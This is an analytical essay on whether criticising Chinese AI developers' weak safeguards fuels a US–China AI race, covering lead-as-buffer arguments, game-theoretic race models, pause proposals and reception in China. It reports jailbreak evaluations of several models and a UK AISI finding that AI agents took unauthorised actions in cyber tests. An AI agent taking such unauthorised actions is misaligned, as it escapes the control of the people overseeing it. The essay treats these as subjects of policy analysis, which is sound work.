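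Opponents of AI legislation had said that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct." One American law can hold back OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together, but he saw no comparable way to bind both American and Chinese companies. He also said his own plan might be futile.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more forceful version of the argument in June 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*. He expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up enormously. At critical moments, developers might have to delay for six months or devote much of their computing power to alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. He thinks a two-year lead would leave room for this but a two-month lead would not.

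Amodei and Aschenbrenner worry about Chinese carelessness for different reasons. Amodei fears that a rival would have an unsafe system. Aschenbrenner fears that China could get through the intelligence explosion first if it had stolen American models and took fewer precautions.

A finding that DeepSeek skimps on safeguards would support Aschenbrenner's worry only if skimping saves much time. Scott Alexander's estimates in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggest that at present it doesn't. He guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows a large company $25 million for similar work, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that he expected GPT-6 to cost to train. People at AI laboratories told him that delay and complexity bring the real figure closer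 to 1%. He adds perhaps another 1% for the outside audits and chip-tracking that safety advocates may ask for next. An American model that could have been ten times the size of China's best would then be about 9.8 times as large.

Alexander offers these numbers to people who fear that safety rules will make America lose the race, but they apply to China as well. If safety measures add 1% to the cost of a model, a Chinese developer that skips them saves 1%, which isn't enough to overtake anyone. But in the middle of an intelligence explosion, caution might cause a six-month delay when six months is decisive. Tests of R1 or K3 are little help in predicting whether Beijing would be cautious then, because that depends on a future government decision.

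### What the lead would have to buy

Amodei's two-year lead was an illustration, and the real lead may be much shorter. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier. If the United States used six of those months for safety, it would have two left, which Aschenbrenner considers no margin at all. The gap in whatever matters most for military power could be larger than CAISI's benchmarks show. But if eight months is even roughly right, the United States doesn't have much of a lead to use for safety.

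A lead in AI may also be hard to keep. *Against racing to AGI* cites a five-level scale of security for AI companies, on which only the top level would stop a determined and well-funded state. Observers generally put the companies at level two or three. A state that steals a model's weights can wipe out a lead without doing the research, provided it has the skill to use them. Alexander concludes that some safety rules may therefore protect the lead, which advocates of racing tend to overlook. He describes California's SB 53, a law that grew out of concern about AI safety, as the strictest AI cybersecurity rule in force, because it makes large developers report how they protect unreleased weights.

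Someone also has to decide to use the lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would treat safety as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. Trump cited the American lead as his reason for cancelling the signing of his order on testing. Amodei argues that a lead is a reason to test more, but a longer lead won't improve safety if the president treats it as a reason to test less.

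How America gets its lead also matters. Amodei distinguished between speeding up one's own development and holding the rival back. He thought some acceleration would be necessary, but he preferred export controls because they widen the gap without using up the time available for care, as acceleration does. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study models at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them, so they know less at every stage about how to make the next one safe.

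The lead-as-buffer argument therefore supports chip controls much better than it supports deregulation. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, ten times as much if smuggling continued, and about twice as much if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips. The drop from 10 to 9.8 is tiny by comparison. He complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, also favour selling the chips. Worry about careless Chinese developers isn't a good argument for that combination, though there may be others.

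### The case for an agreement

Rendall and colleagues observe that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. If a Chinese system escaped control, Americans would suffer along with everyone else. On this view, evidence that a rival is careless is a reason to help it. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

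Dario Amodei, a prominent advocate of staying ahead of China, told ChinaTalk he hoped DeepSeek would copy Anthropic's safety methods. Critics of racing also want Chinese developers to have better safety techniques. A report that identifies exactly where a model's safeguards fail would help anyone supplying those techniques.

Sharing methods doesn't oblige anyone to use them. To create that obligation, *Against racing to AGI* proposes enforceable international agreements, which could require safety tests and monitoring or, if the risks seemed too high, rule out building AGI for the time being. Each side would verify the other's compliance, and enforcement, probably through severe economic sanctions, would make cheating expensive. Training the most capable models still takes large data centres, which are relatively easy to monitor, though more efficient algorithms may eventually make them unnecessary.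 Inspectors might also learn commercial or military secrets, so a workable system would have to show whether a country is complying without revealing much else.

An agreement on minimum safeguards for open-weight models would be easier to monitor than a limit on a country's computing power. Anyone can download the weights and test the model's safeguards, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, without visiting a data centre. But the agreement wouldn't limit what China built in secret, and the tests would come after the release, when nobody could recall the weights.

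Aschenbrenner thinks a safety treaty is "fanciful." He argues that a government that fears superintelligence will also see that falling months behind could be permanent, so each side would be too tempted to break out of an agreement and too afraid that the other would. He points to the poor record of climate treaties on what he considers an easier problem. He wants the United States to win a secure lead first and then use it to impose safety rules on everyone else, as it did with nuclear non-proliferation.

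Rendall and colleagues note that that plan also depends on China, which would have to watch America approach superintelligence without launching a preventive war, and then either give in or let itself be disarmed without losses America would find unacceptable. They are no surer than Aschenbrenner that states would accept the monitoring a moratorium requires. They are more hopeful about joint safety research, which could succeed even if the more ambitious schemes fail.

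Carelessness by Chinese AI companies is weak evidence that China would break an agreement, because the party to it would be the Chinese state. A company that releases a model with weak safeguards when no treaty forbids it hasn't broken a promise, and we can infer little from the release about what the company would do if its own government enforced a rule. Evidence that the Chinese government had ignored violations of a rule it had agreed to would be a much stronger reason for scepticism.

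In the same interview, Amodei told people who want a pause that their "number one task" should be to produce convincing evidence of danger. He thought treaties might otherwise make things perhaps 10% safer, and that only proof of a threat to every country, including the United States and China, could change the default of racing. This gives safety researchers a reason to publish what they find about Chinese models. But to serve Amodei's purpose, the evidence has to show something about AI in general, because a finding that one company's chatbot has poor filters gives American developers no reason to worry about their own systems.

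### An invented example

A small payoff table can show where the two arguments differ, and *Against racing to AGI* uses several. The first presents the situation as racers see it, as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 points if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, although both countries would be better off if neither raced.

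The paper then lowers the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a leader may not be able to dominate anyone. Even then, holding back never does better than racing, and it ties only if the rival also holds back. The last step changes the result by raising the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. The situation is then a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if it trusts the other to do the same. The numbers only rank the outcomes, but the sequence suggests that pointing out the dangers of racing isn't enough to make restraint attractive, and that cooperation has to offer something too.

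The payoffs in the table below are invented. America can hold back or race, and China holds back with probability p. Before any finding about Chinese developers, America's average payoff is 4p if it holds back and 3p + (1 − p) if it races, so holding back is better when p is above one half.

| What Americans conclude | Both hold back | America races alone | Both race | America holds back alone | Holding back is better when |
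|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the finding | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | p > 1/2 |
| Careless AI is equally disastrous whether or not America races | 4 | 3 | −1 | −1 | p > 0 |
| It is much worse if China gets there unopposed | 4 | 3 | −1 | −3 | p > 2/3 |

In the second row, Americans conclude from the finding that if China races, they will suffer a disaster whatever they do. Racing then gives them no protection, so holding back is better if there is any chance that China will hold back too. In the third row, they believe the same finding but think racing would spare them the worst of the disaster. To hold back, they now need to be more confident than before that China will do the same.

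The payoffs affect the choice only through d, the amount by which holding back alone is worse than both countries racing. Holding back is better when p is above d/(1 + d), and d is 1 in the first row, 0 in the second and 2 in the third. So anyone who says that Chinese carelessness is a reason to race is claiming that America could substantially reduce the harm by racing. That is plausible if America would have a long lead and use it to improve safety, but much less plausible if the race makes American companies careless too. *Against racing to AGI* mentions but doesn't pursue the possibility that extinction would be considerably worse than domination by a rival. If so, d could be negative, in which case holding back would be better even if China were certain to race. The paper takes no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, because it doesn't consider any country certain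 to do so.

A safety finding might also lower p. Suppose Americans thought there was a 60% chance that China would hold back, and a report on DeepSeek cut that to 40%. With the payoffs in the first row, the expected payoff from holding back falls from 2.4 to 1.6 and the expected payoff from racing falls from 2.2 to 1.8, so they should switch to racing. They shouldn't switch if the payoffs are those in the second row. This may be the most common way for a safety finding to help the race narrative, because people easily go from thinking "this company is careless" to thinking "these people can't be trusted." That inference is poor, for the reasons given above about companies and states.

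The value of p also depends partly on what America does, since American racing can persuade China that it has to race too. An official who cites a safety finding as proof that China will never stop, and who calls for faster development, gives Beijing a reason to expect less restraint from America.

### Enmity and the value of a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

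Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the set of safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its own.

Lower enmity makes the race safer in every version of the model. In the version where nobody knows how capable any team is, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the level of enmity. With two teams and μ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if enmity is 1, 33% if it is 0.75, and zero if it is 0.5.

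Criticizing a rival's safety can strengthen a team's reason to race even if it doesn't raise enmity (e), which measures how bad the team thinks the rival's success would be. Armstrong and colleagues solve their model for teams that follow the same rule in choosing safety, but we can also ask what happens if one team is known to be more careless. Winning with safety level s is worth s on average, and letting a rival win with safety level r is worth r(1 − e), so the stake in winning is s − r(1 − e). If r is close to zero, the stake is about s whatever the value of e, as it would be at maximum enmity. In this model, even a team with no enmity has a strong reason to beat a reckless rival, and it can improve its chances only by cutting its own precautions.

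This is the best theoretical support I know of for the complaint against criticizing Chinese developers.

However, real teams can teach each other, which is the remedy the model leaves out, and anything that raises r shrinks the stake again.

The model also contains a version of the lead-as-buffer argument. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.6 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if enmity is 1. In this model, Amodei is right that a longer lead increases safety. But a policy that doubles both the lead and enmity leaves safety unchanged, and export controls plausibly increase both.

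Hawkish framing creates hostility more directly than a test result does. When Lutnick presented CAISI's results as a contest between American AI and "adversary AI", he gave people a reason to fear Chinese success as well as Chinese accidents. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to Aschenbrenner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that treating AI as a matter of national security helps create the dangerous world that the essay claims to describe. A report could describe the same weak safeguards as a threat to America or as a threat to everybody.

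Armstrong and colleagues modeled an AI race and found that it is always safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. By that standard, CAISI's estimates of how far China lags are more hazardous than its findings on jailbreaks. But setting policy by this result would be rash, because the model has no regulators or treaties, and agreements depend on information.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development in a simple race, without knowing how long it would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it added to the player's own risk, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The data didn't support the expected difference between these groups. Early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of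 falling behind explained unsafe choices better than the maximum risk did.

If governments behave like the players in the experiment, warning them about danger may slow them less than reassuring them about their rival would, and news of a careless rival could make them more careless. But each player bore only their own risk, whereas an AI that escaped human control would threaten both countries. That shared danger is the main reason to expect an agreement to work.

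### The pause debate of 2026

Most pause proposals ask both countries to slow down, so the objection that China would not stop applies to a one-sided pause, which their advocates rarely propose. Alexander quotes PauseAI, which he calls the most extreme organization of this kind, as asking primarily for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. His 1–2% figure doesn't cover a pause by America alone, which could use up much of its lead.

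In 2026 the blog Continuations proposed that Trump use Xi Jinping's visit in September to agree on a slowdown, and compared the idea to Nixon's trip to China. It argued that AI systems that improve themselves will need far more computing capacity, so even a coarse agreement would delay them significantly. It answered the objection that the two countries don't trust each other by pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union didn't either. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so the precedent is only partly reassuring. Inspectors can count data centres, though, which is a good reason to begin with them.

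Amodei's public position also developed. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a June 2026 essay in which he treated AI as a strategic weapon of states, while Anthropic called for binding audits of the most capable models. A developer can treat AI as a contest between states and still support rules at home. In September, Amodei published another essay calling on the industry to pace its development.

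Trump rejected calls for a slowdown that month. Rendall and colleagues quote him as insisting that "we are leading China, and all others", and that this would continue. In the quoted remarks, he relies on the American lead and does not mention how safe Chinese models are, so he could have made the same argument even if every Chinese developer had passed every safety test.

Contact with China can itself draw criticism, as it did when Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with Chinese scientists. Rendall and colleagues, however, regard bringing Chinese experts into international safety forums as an important first step. In September the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI. Amodei had said in 2025 that, as he understood it, the Chinese side had shown little interest in earlier American delegations. The announcement is slight evidence that this has changed, though a dialogue falls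 far short of an agreement to slow AI development.

If the talks ever turn to safety standards, the findings about Chinese models could help negotiators reach an agreement, because they would need to know which safeguards fail and how to test them. They would also need the same information about American models before Beijing had any reason to accept the terms.

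## How foreign safety criticism is received in China

In February 2025, ChinaTalk podcast host Jordan Schneider asked Dario Amodei whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek. Amodei said its engineers seemed talented. He then described Anthropic's tests of whether a model will give out bioweapons information that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", he said, because it had no blocks at all against producing such information. He didn't think current models were dangerous in this way yet, but said they might be later that year or the next. He advised DeepSeek to take the risk seriously, and said he would like it even better if its engineers came to work in America.

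On its own, this is ordinary safety criticism with a caveat and some advice. But Amodei runs one of DeepSeek's competitors, and earlier in the interview, while arguing for chip controls, he had recommended that Washington ban the H20, an Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could still buy. If foreign criticism weakens Chinese support for cooperation, as the complaint's third premise claims, the effect should be visible here.

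### What Chinese commentators said

Several WeChat accounts published full translations of Schneider's interview with Amodei, in which Amodei criticized authoritarian government. One translation that included the passage on authoritarianism disappeared, but others stayed up, as did a video on the site Bilibili. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* collected some of the responses.

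The best-known line comes from a WeChat account on AI trends, which wrote that AI safety is important and nobody would deny it, but warned against people "using 'AI safety' as a shield to enforce technological hegemony." An account about venture capital called Amodei's double standards astonishing. It summarized him as saying that DeepSeek's model is unsafe and that Chinese researchers have no future at the cutting edge because they can't get the best chips, so they might as well move to the United States. A third account said he had openly exposed the logic behind American measures against China.

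Not everyone was angry. A Weibo user observed that Amodei still played down DeepSeek's achievements but now counted it among the few companies able to train leading models. The user also noted that people on X were already annoyed by how often Anthropic's model, Claude, blocked content in the name of safety.

The most careful reading came from an investment blog. The blogger took Amodei to be saying that containing China matters more than AI safety, since America could concentrate on making its own technology safe if China were weak. This, the blogger added, "subtly shifts responsibility for AI safety risks onto China." This reading is a little unfair to Amodei, who also wanted American companies to test their models whatever China did. But the blogger noticed that Amodei's plan does make the time America has for caution depend on how far behind China is.

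We can't tell from these posts what Chinese people think. ChinaTalk's staff chose a few examples from the reactions they happened to see, and didn't count how many were hostile. They identify none of the writers as a regulator or a DeepSeek employee. WeChat also removes posts, so the remaining ones are a skewed selection. Nobody asked the writers what they had thought about cooperating with America before the interview, so we can't say that it changed their minds.

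The quoted posts show that the criticism reached Chinese readers mostly intact, and that a reader can distrust the critic and still accept that the problem is real. None of the writers argued that Amodei's test result was wrong. They objected to his motives and to what he wanted Washington to do about it.

### The finding and the chip controls

The interview combined a safety finding with a policy, so the hostility could have been a response to either. Reactions to the policy when no finding came with it could help separate the two.

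Shortly before the interview, Amodei had published an essay on his website arguing for export controls. Alex Lo responded with *The paradox that is free and open technology from 'autocratic' China* in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper that Alibaba owns. "But of course they would say that", he wrote of Amodei and Sam Altman, whose businesses DeepSeek's cheap, open models threatened. Lo made much the same charge of self-interest as the WeChat accounts, although he was responding to talk of "authoritarian AI" and the call for controls, not to a test of bioweapons information. Advocating export controls therefore seems to be enough to provoke the charge.

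Some people at Chinese laboratories still linked chips to safety eighteen months later. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations around that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society found that export controls and blacklists of Chinese firms had replaced tariffs as the main grievance. Several people at Chinese laboratories told him that if the United States really cared about safety, it would make more computing power available, because laboratories that are short of it test less thoroughly.

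This argument suits people who want chips, and I'm not sure how true it is. If Scott Alexander is roughly right that safety work costs a large American laboratory about 1% of what it spends on training, a shortage of chips isn't stopping companies from testing, though a smaller company would feel the fixed costs more. Whether or not the argument is sound, the people making it discount American talk of safety because of American chip policy. Graylin also reports that the people he met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. That doubt has more to do with government conduct than with published research.

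Each side suspects that the other is really talking about chips when it talks about safety. On the American side, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, critics of dialogue expect Beijing to use AI talks as a cover for complaining about export controls.

An independent researcher who has no position on export controls should therefore meet less of this resentment than Amodei did, though it is hard to say how much less. A reader in Beijing who has heard Amodei, Lutnick and a Senate committee on the subject may not consider whether the next American report comes from someone with different aims.

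### The people who argue for safety in China

The third premise matters most for the fairly small group of people inside China who want tighter safeguards and need to persuade officials and companies. If foreign criticism makes their work harder, it could do damage that would not show up in any survey of WeChat.

Many of the people in China who have raised concerns about AI safety are senior scientists. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should rise at the same rate. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of the field in China, said in 2022 that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security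 products. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that these remarks are unlikely to be a show for foreigners, since most were made in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad.

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, acts as an intermediary between scientists, companies and the state. Its founder, Brian Tse, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that it sits on national standards committees, advises government bodies, and helps laboratories write safety frameworks. Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models.

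Since February 2025, China has also had the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as the country's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes but is a coalition of existing institutions, with its address at Tsinghua. Its main job is to represent China abroad, and when it began it showed few signs of testing models itself. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

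Nearly all of these people have positions to protect. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), made after its host spent two weeks in the country, points out that China has no equivalent of the American safety nonprofits, which can pursue an unpopular idea for a decade with one rich donor's support. In China the work happens in universities. The host asked a professor who has published extensively on AI safety whether people there read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed American scenario in which the two countries race to superintelligence. The professor said they didn't because it was "too political." Someone in that position can cite a paper on jailbreaking much more easily than a scenario with Beijing as the antagonist.

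#### When foreign statements helped and when they hurt

Foreign statements have helped these advocates before. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, partly credits the creation of CnAISDA to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and to a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, organized by an American nonprofit. Prominent Chinese figures took part in both, and their participation made AI safety a legitimate subject for policy at home, though still second to economic growth. Huang also signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training the largest models. Two years later he still credited the letter with delaying GPT-5, which is implausible.

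All of these warnings were about a danger common to everyone, and the people making them invited Chinese scientists to join in. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, by contrast, the White House announced that it intended America to get ahead. By Samm Sacks's account, the participant in Shanghai said that the plan made things very hard for people arguing for guardrails. The participant was presumably thinking of the objection that America will get ahead, which anyone in Beijing who proposes to slow a release for more testing has to answer. American advocates of regulation face the same objection about China. A month before the plan came out, Singer and colleagues had listed hawkish attitudes in both countries among the obstacles to CnAISDA's work with the United States.

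But that is one remark, and the following year went better for Chinese advocates than it suggested. In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave the conference's keynote address himself and spoke of the risk of losing control of AI. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert responses, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI specifically. She doubts that it means China's leaders worry about misaligned systems the way safety researchers do. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, is more impressed, saying that China's safety community has made a lot of progress in a year and that its institutions could now be serious counterparts for foreign ones.

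Chinese research on AI safety has also grown, from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by the middle of 2026, according to Concordia's database as reported by The Cognitive Revolution. (Anthropic sponsors the podcast, though the host paid for his own trip.) During the same period, CAISI published its evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi, and American officials talked constantly about beating China. Chinese advocacy might have grown faster without them, but these numbers show little sign that foreign criticism seriously damages it.

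Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group gives a reason why foreign concern might even help. In DigiChina's collection, she argues that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem as long as those models lagged. Now that the models are close to the best, Beijing wants to look like a credible leader, so it has to show that it shares the worries of people abroad, particularly in countries where it hopes to sell. She allows that this may be opportunism and that action may not follow. Still, if she is right, Beijing would work to avoid a reputation for carelessness, which foreign criticism helps create.

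Graylin heard less encouraging views from the companies. He says loss of control is still largely absent from laboratories' priorities, and that proposals framed around it are unlikely to get far in China. He thinks proposals about bad actors in the cyber, biological and chemical domains would do better. Amodei's complaint about DeepSeek was of this second kind.

### How Chinese researchers use foreign findings

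Chinese researchers read foreign safety work and build on it. The host of The Cognitive Revolution attended the opening of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua in July 2026, where he saw slides with the logos of METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI, whose work was presented as prior work and inspiration. He also reports that one large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that writes a daily report on American discussion of AI safety.

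Chinese commentators can also use foreign findings about American companies. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken 19 unauthorized actions during controlled cyber tests. Within ten days, Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua, cited the report in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) to illustrate how hard it is to keep increasingly capable systems under control, then turned to Xi's speech in Shanghai. The report has obvious appeal because it comes from the British government and reflects badly on the two American companies best known for safety. American senators made similar use of a newspaper's experiment with DeepSeek.

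Chinese institutions also criticize Chinese models. A state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. An official in Beijing who wants tighter rules can therefore cite domestic evidence without relying on foreign critics such as Amodei. This evidence also makes foreign criticism harder to dismiss as an American invention.

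### Research on foreign shaming

Political scientists have studied what happens when one government publicly condemns another, mostly over human rights. Rochelle Terman argues that governments are quickest to condemn their rivals, but that a rival's condemnation is the easiest to ignore, and leaders can win support at home by defying it. In her account, friendly governments criticize each other less often but more effectively. Terman and Erik Voeten studied the Universal Periodic Review, a United Nations process in which governments comment on each other's human rights records. They found that countries went easier on their partners and were more willing to accept recommendations from them.

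In survey experiments in China, Jamie Gruffydd-Jones showed randomly chosen respondents news of foreign criticism of the country's human rights record and compared their views with those of people who hadn't seen it. Criticism from the United States could make people think better of the record, apparently because they took it as an attack on the country. Criticism from a less hostile source didn't have the same effect. He also found that Chinese state media sometimes readily report American pressure, which makes sense if it rallies readers behind the government. That may be one reason Amodei's remarks about authoritarianism circulated as freely as they did, though WeChat accounts aren't state media and had their own reasons to publish.

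On this evidence, Amodei was close to the worst possible messenger, and CAISI is no better placed. But shaming should be less likely to backfire over product safety than over human rights. Condemning the treatment of dissidents challenges the Communist Party's right to rule as it does, whereas a report that a chatbot explains how to make a pathogen challenges a company's engineering, and the party has no wish to defend that result. The experiments also measured what citizens think of their government, and an engineer deciding how to train the next model or an official drafting a standard is not much like a survey respondent.

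Companies have customers as well. Graylin and colleagues report that text-based AI earns little inside China, and that a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from abroad. A foreign bank that reads about hijacked agents can buy another model, and no government accused of human rights abuses faces anything quite like that. (The bank may of course decide that the cheaper model is worth the risk.)

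Graylin describes DeepSeek as now partly state-owned and as a national champion whose value rests on its brand and on the expectation of state support. Many Chinese readers will hear an attack on DeepSeek as an attack on China, though they might not hear criticism of a lesser-known company such as Zhipu that way. The research on shaming therefore probably applies best to DeepSeek, which is also the company foreigners criticize most.

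### Whether developers change

The criticism might be worth some resentment if it changed what Chinese developers do, but the early signs were not good. R1-0528, which DeepSeek released a few months after the interview, still complied with harmful requests almost every time in CAISI's jailbreaking tests. Those tests differed from Anthropic's, but the result doesn't suggest that anyone had rushed to add safeguards. More than a year later, the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 were also weak.

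Public promises have not worked well either. The Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit never published the risk frameworks they had promised, according to The Cognitive Revolution. The host's best guess is that companies and officials in China both see standard-setting as the government's job, so a company that published its own framework would be overstepping. Five of ten Chinese companies do publish safety evaluations. The host also concedes that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones, but he thinks much of the gap between the countries would disappear if OpenAI and Anthropic were excluded.

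That comparison matters because American companies other than those two have faced at least as much criticism, in their own language and from their own legislators. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names five companies, all American, that published and updated fuller safety frameworks, and notes that they did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Perhaps companies anywhere take these steps mainly because of law rather than criticism.

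Amodei had made a similar point to ChinaTalk. He said companies in the West behave better partly because legislators might step in, and a responsible company that sets an example makes careless ones a target. No such authority oversees both American and Chinese companies, but Chinese companies are subject to a strict authority of their own.

Tse described to The Cognitive Revolution how that authority works. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first register it and test it for 31 risks. On one set of questions, at least 96% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also gives the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, access to the model before release. Officials try it and send comments, and the company retrains it, sometimes over several rounds, until they are satisfied. So Chinese developers do change their models when the objection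 comes from someone with the power to block the launch.

Those officials look mostly for forbidden political content, so the system does less about bioweapons than its severity suggests. But what they look for can change. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, overhauled its safety benchmark to give much more attention to the most severe risks. A foreign finding that persuades someone on a standards committee could reach DeepSeek this way, even if DeepSeek's managers were unmoved by the original interview. I know of no case where anyone has traced a finding all the way through a committee to a developer.

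Foreign critics are also well placed to notice a gap in the Chinese rules, which apply to services offered to the public and not to the models themselves. The rules don't cover a model that a company uses only for internal research or sells only to other businesses, and they don't protect anyone abroad from an open-weight model that runs without the Chinese service's filters. The host of The Cognitive Revolution found officials and researchers fairly relaxed about this, because they believe they could still get a dangerous model taken down inside China. People outside China can't do that, and they would bear most of the risk from an open-weight model that helps with bioweapons. Chinese regulators have less reason to look for that risk unless someone abroad tells them about it.

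A researcher could partly settle whether Amodei's remark influenced DeepSeek by putting the same bioweapons questions to every model the company has released since R1. Concordia has already tested how DeepSeek's models refuse biological requests. If refusals have increased, it would be harder to determine whether the change was due to Amodei, Chinese regulators, or customers who asked for it.

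## Whether holding back creates a double standard

A researcher who faults OpenAI for something but excuses DeepSeek for the same thing, or the reverse, has a double standard. In arguments over Chinese AI, some people accuse safety researchers of sparing Chinese developers the criticism they direct at American ones. Others accuse Western critics of condemning in Chinese models what they tolerate in Western ones. Both accusations could be true of different people.

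To prove that a critic is lenient toward Chinese developers, one would have to show that the critic knew about the same lapse at a Chinese and an American company, objected only to the American one, and had no good reason to distinguish them. Counting articles isn't enough, because OpenAI attracts more criticism than Zhipu partly by having more users and publishing more for critics to read. To prove that a critic of a Chinese model is hypocritical, one would have to show that the critic knew a Western model had the same flaw and didn't object. Showing that the critic is a competitor, as Amodei is, doesn't prove hypocrisy.

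Chinese commentators accused Amodei of hypocrisy. A security blogger makes the same charge against press coverage of R1 in flyingpenguin's *DeepSeek Jailbreaks and Power as Geopolitical Gaming*. The blogger objects that reporters treat R1's openness as a security flaw when people usually praise open software, and that they dwell on hypothetical bioweapon attacks while overlooking harm AI has already done, such as chatbots influencing suicides. The blogger also sees a contradiction in criticizing DeepSeek both for censorship and for making its models too easy to modify.

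The alleged contradiction is the weakest of these points. A company that can train a model not to discuss Tiananmen Square could presumably train it not to discuss pathogens, so the censorship makes the missing safeguard harder to excuse. The point about documented harm is fairer, but it is a reason to examine every company for more kinds of harm. The coverage did compare R1 with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which had resisted jailbreaking better. To show a double standard, the blogger needed a Western model that had failed the same tests and escaped criticism.

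Some Western models do fail such tests. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, tried to jailbreak four American models under identical conditions and worked out what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. But a safety group published that result, so it hardly shows that safety researchers go easy on American companies. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek is better evidence of hypocrisy, because it left out American companies, such as xAI, that might have made DeepSeek look less unusual.

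### The case against silence

The leniency charge is mostly a warning about what would happen if researchers accepted the complaint against criticizing Chinese developers and kept quiet. Nobody seems to have set out the charge in full, so this is a reconstruction.

The charge of a double standard rests on the principle that similar conduct should be judged similarly. Differences in how capable the models are, how many people can run them, or whether the company can still withdraw them can justify different judgments, but nationality can't. A supporter of silence might answer that political harm is also a relevant difference, since a senator may quote a report on DeepSeek to argue that the US should race China. That harm is real, but it results from the criticism rather than from DeepSeek's conduct. It may be a reason to say less about DeepSeek, but not to judge its testing more favorably.

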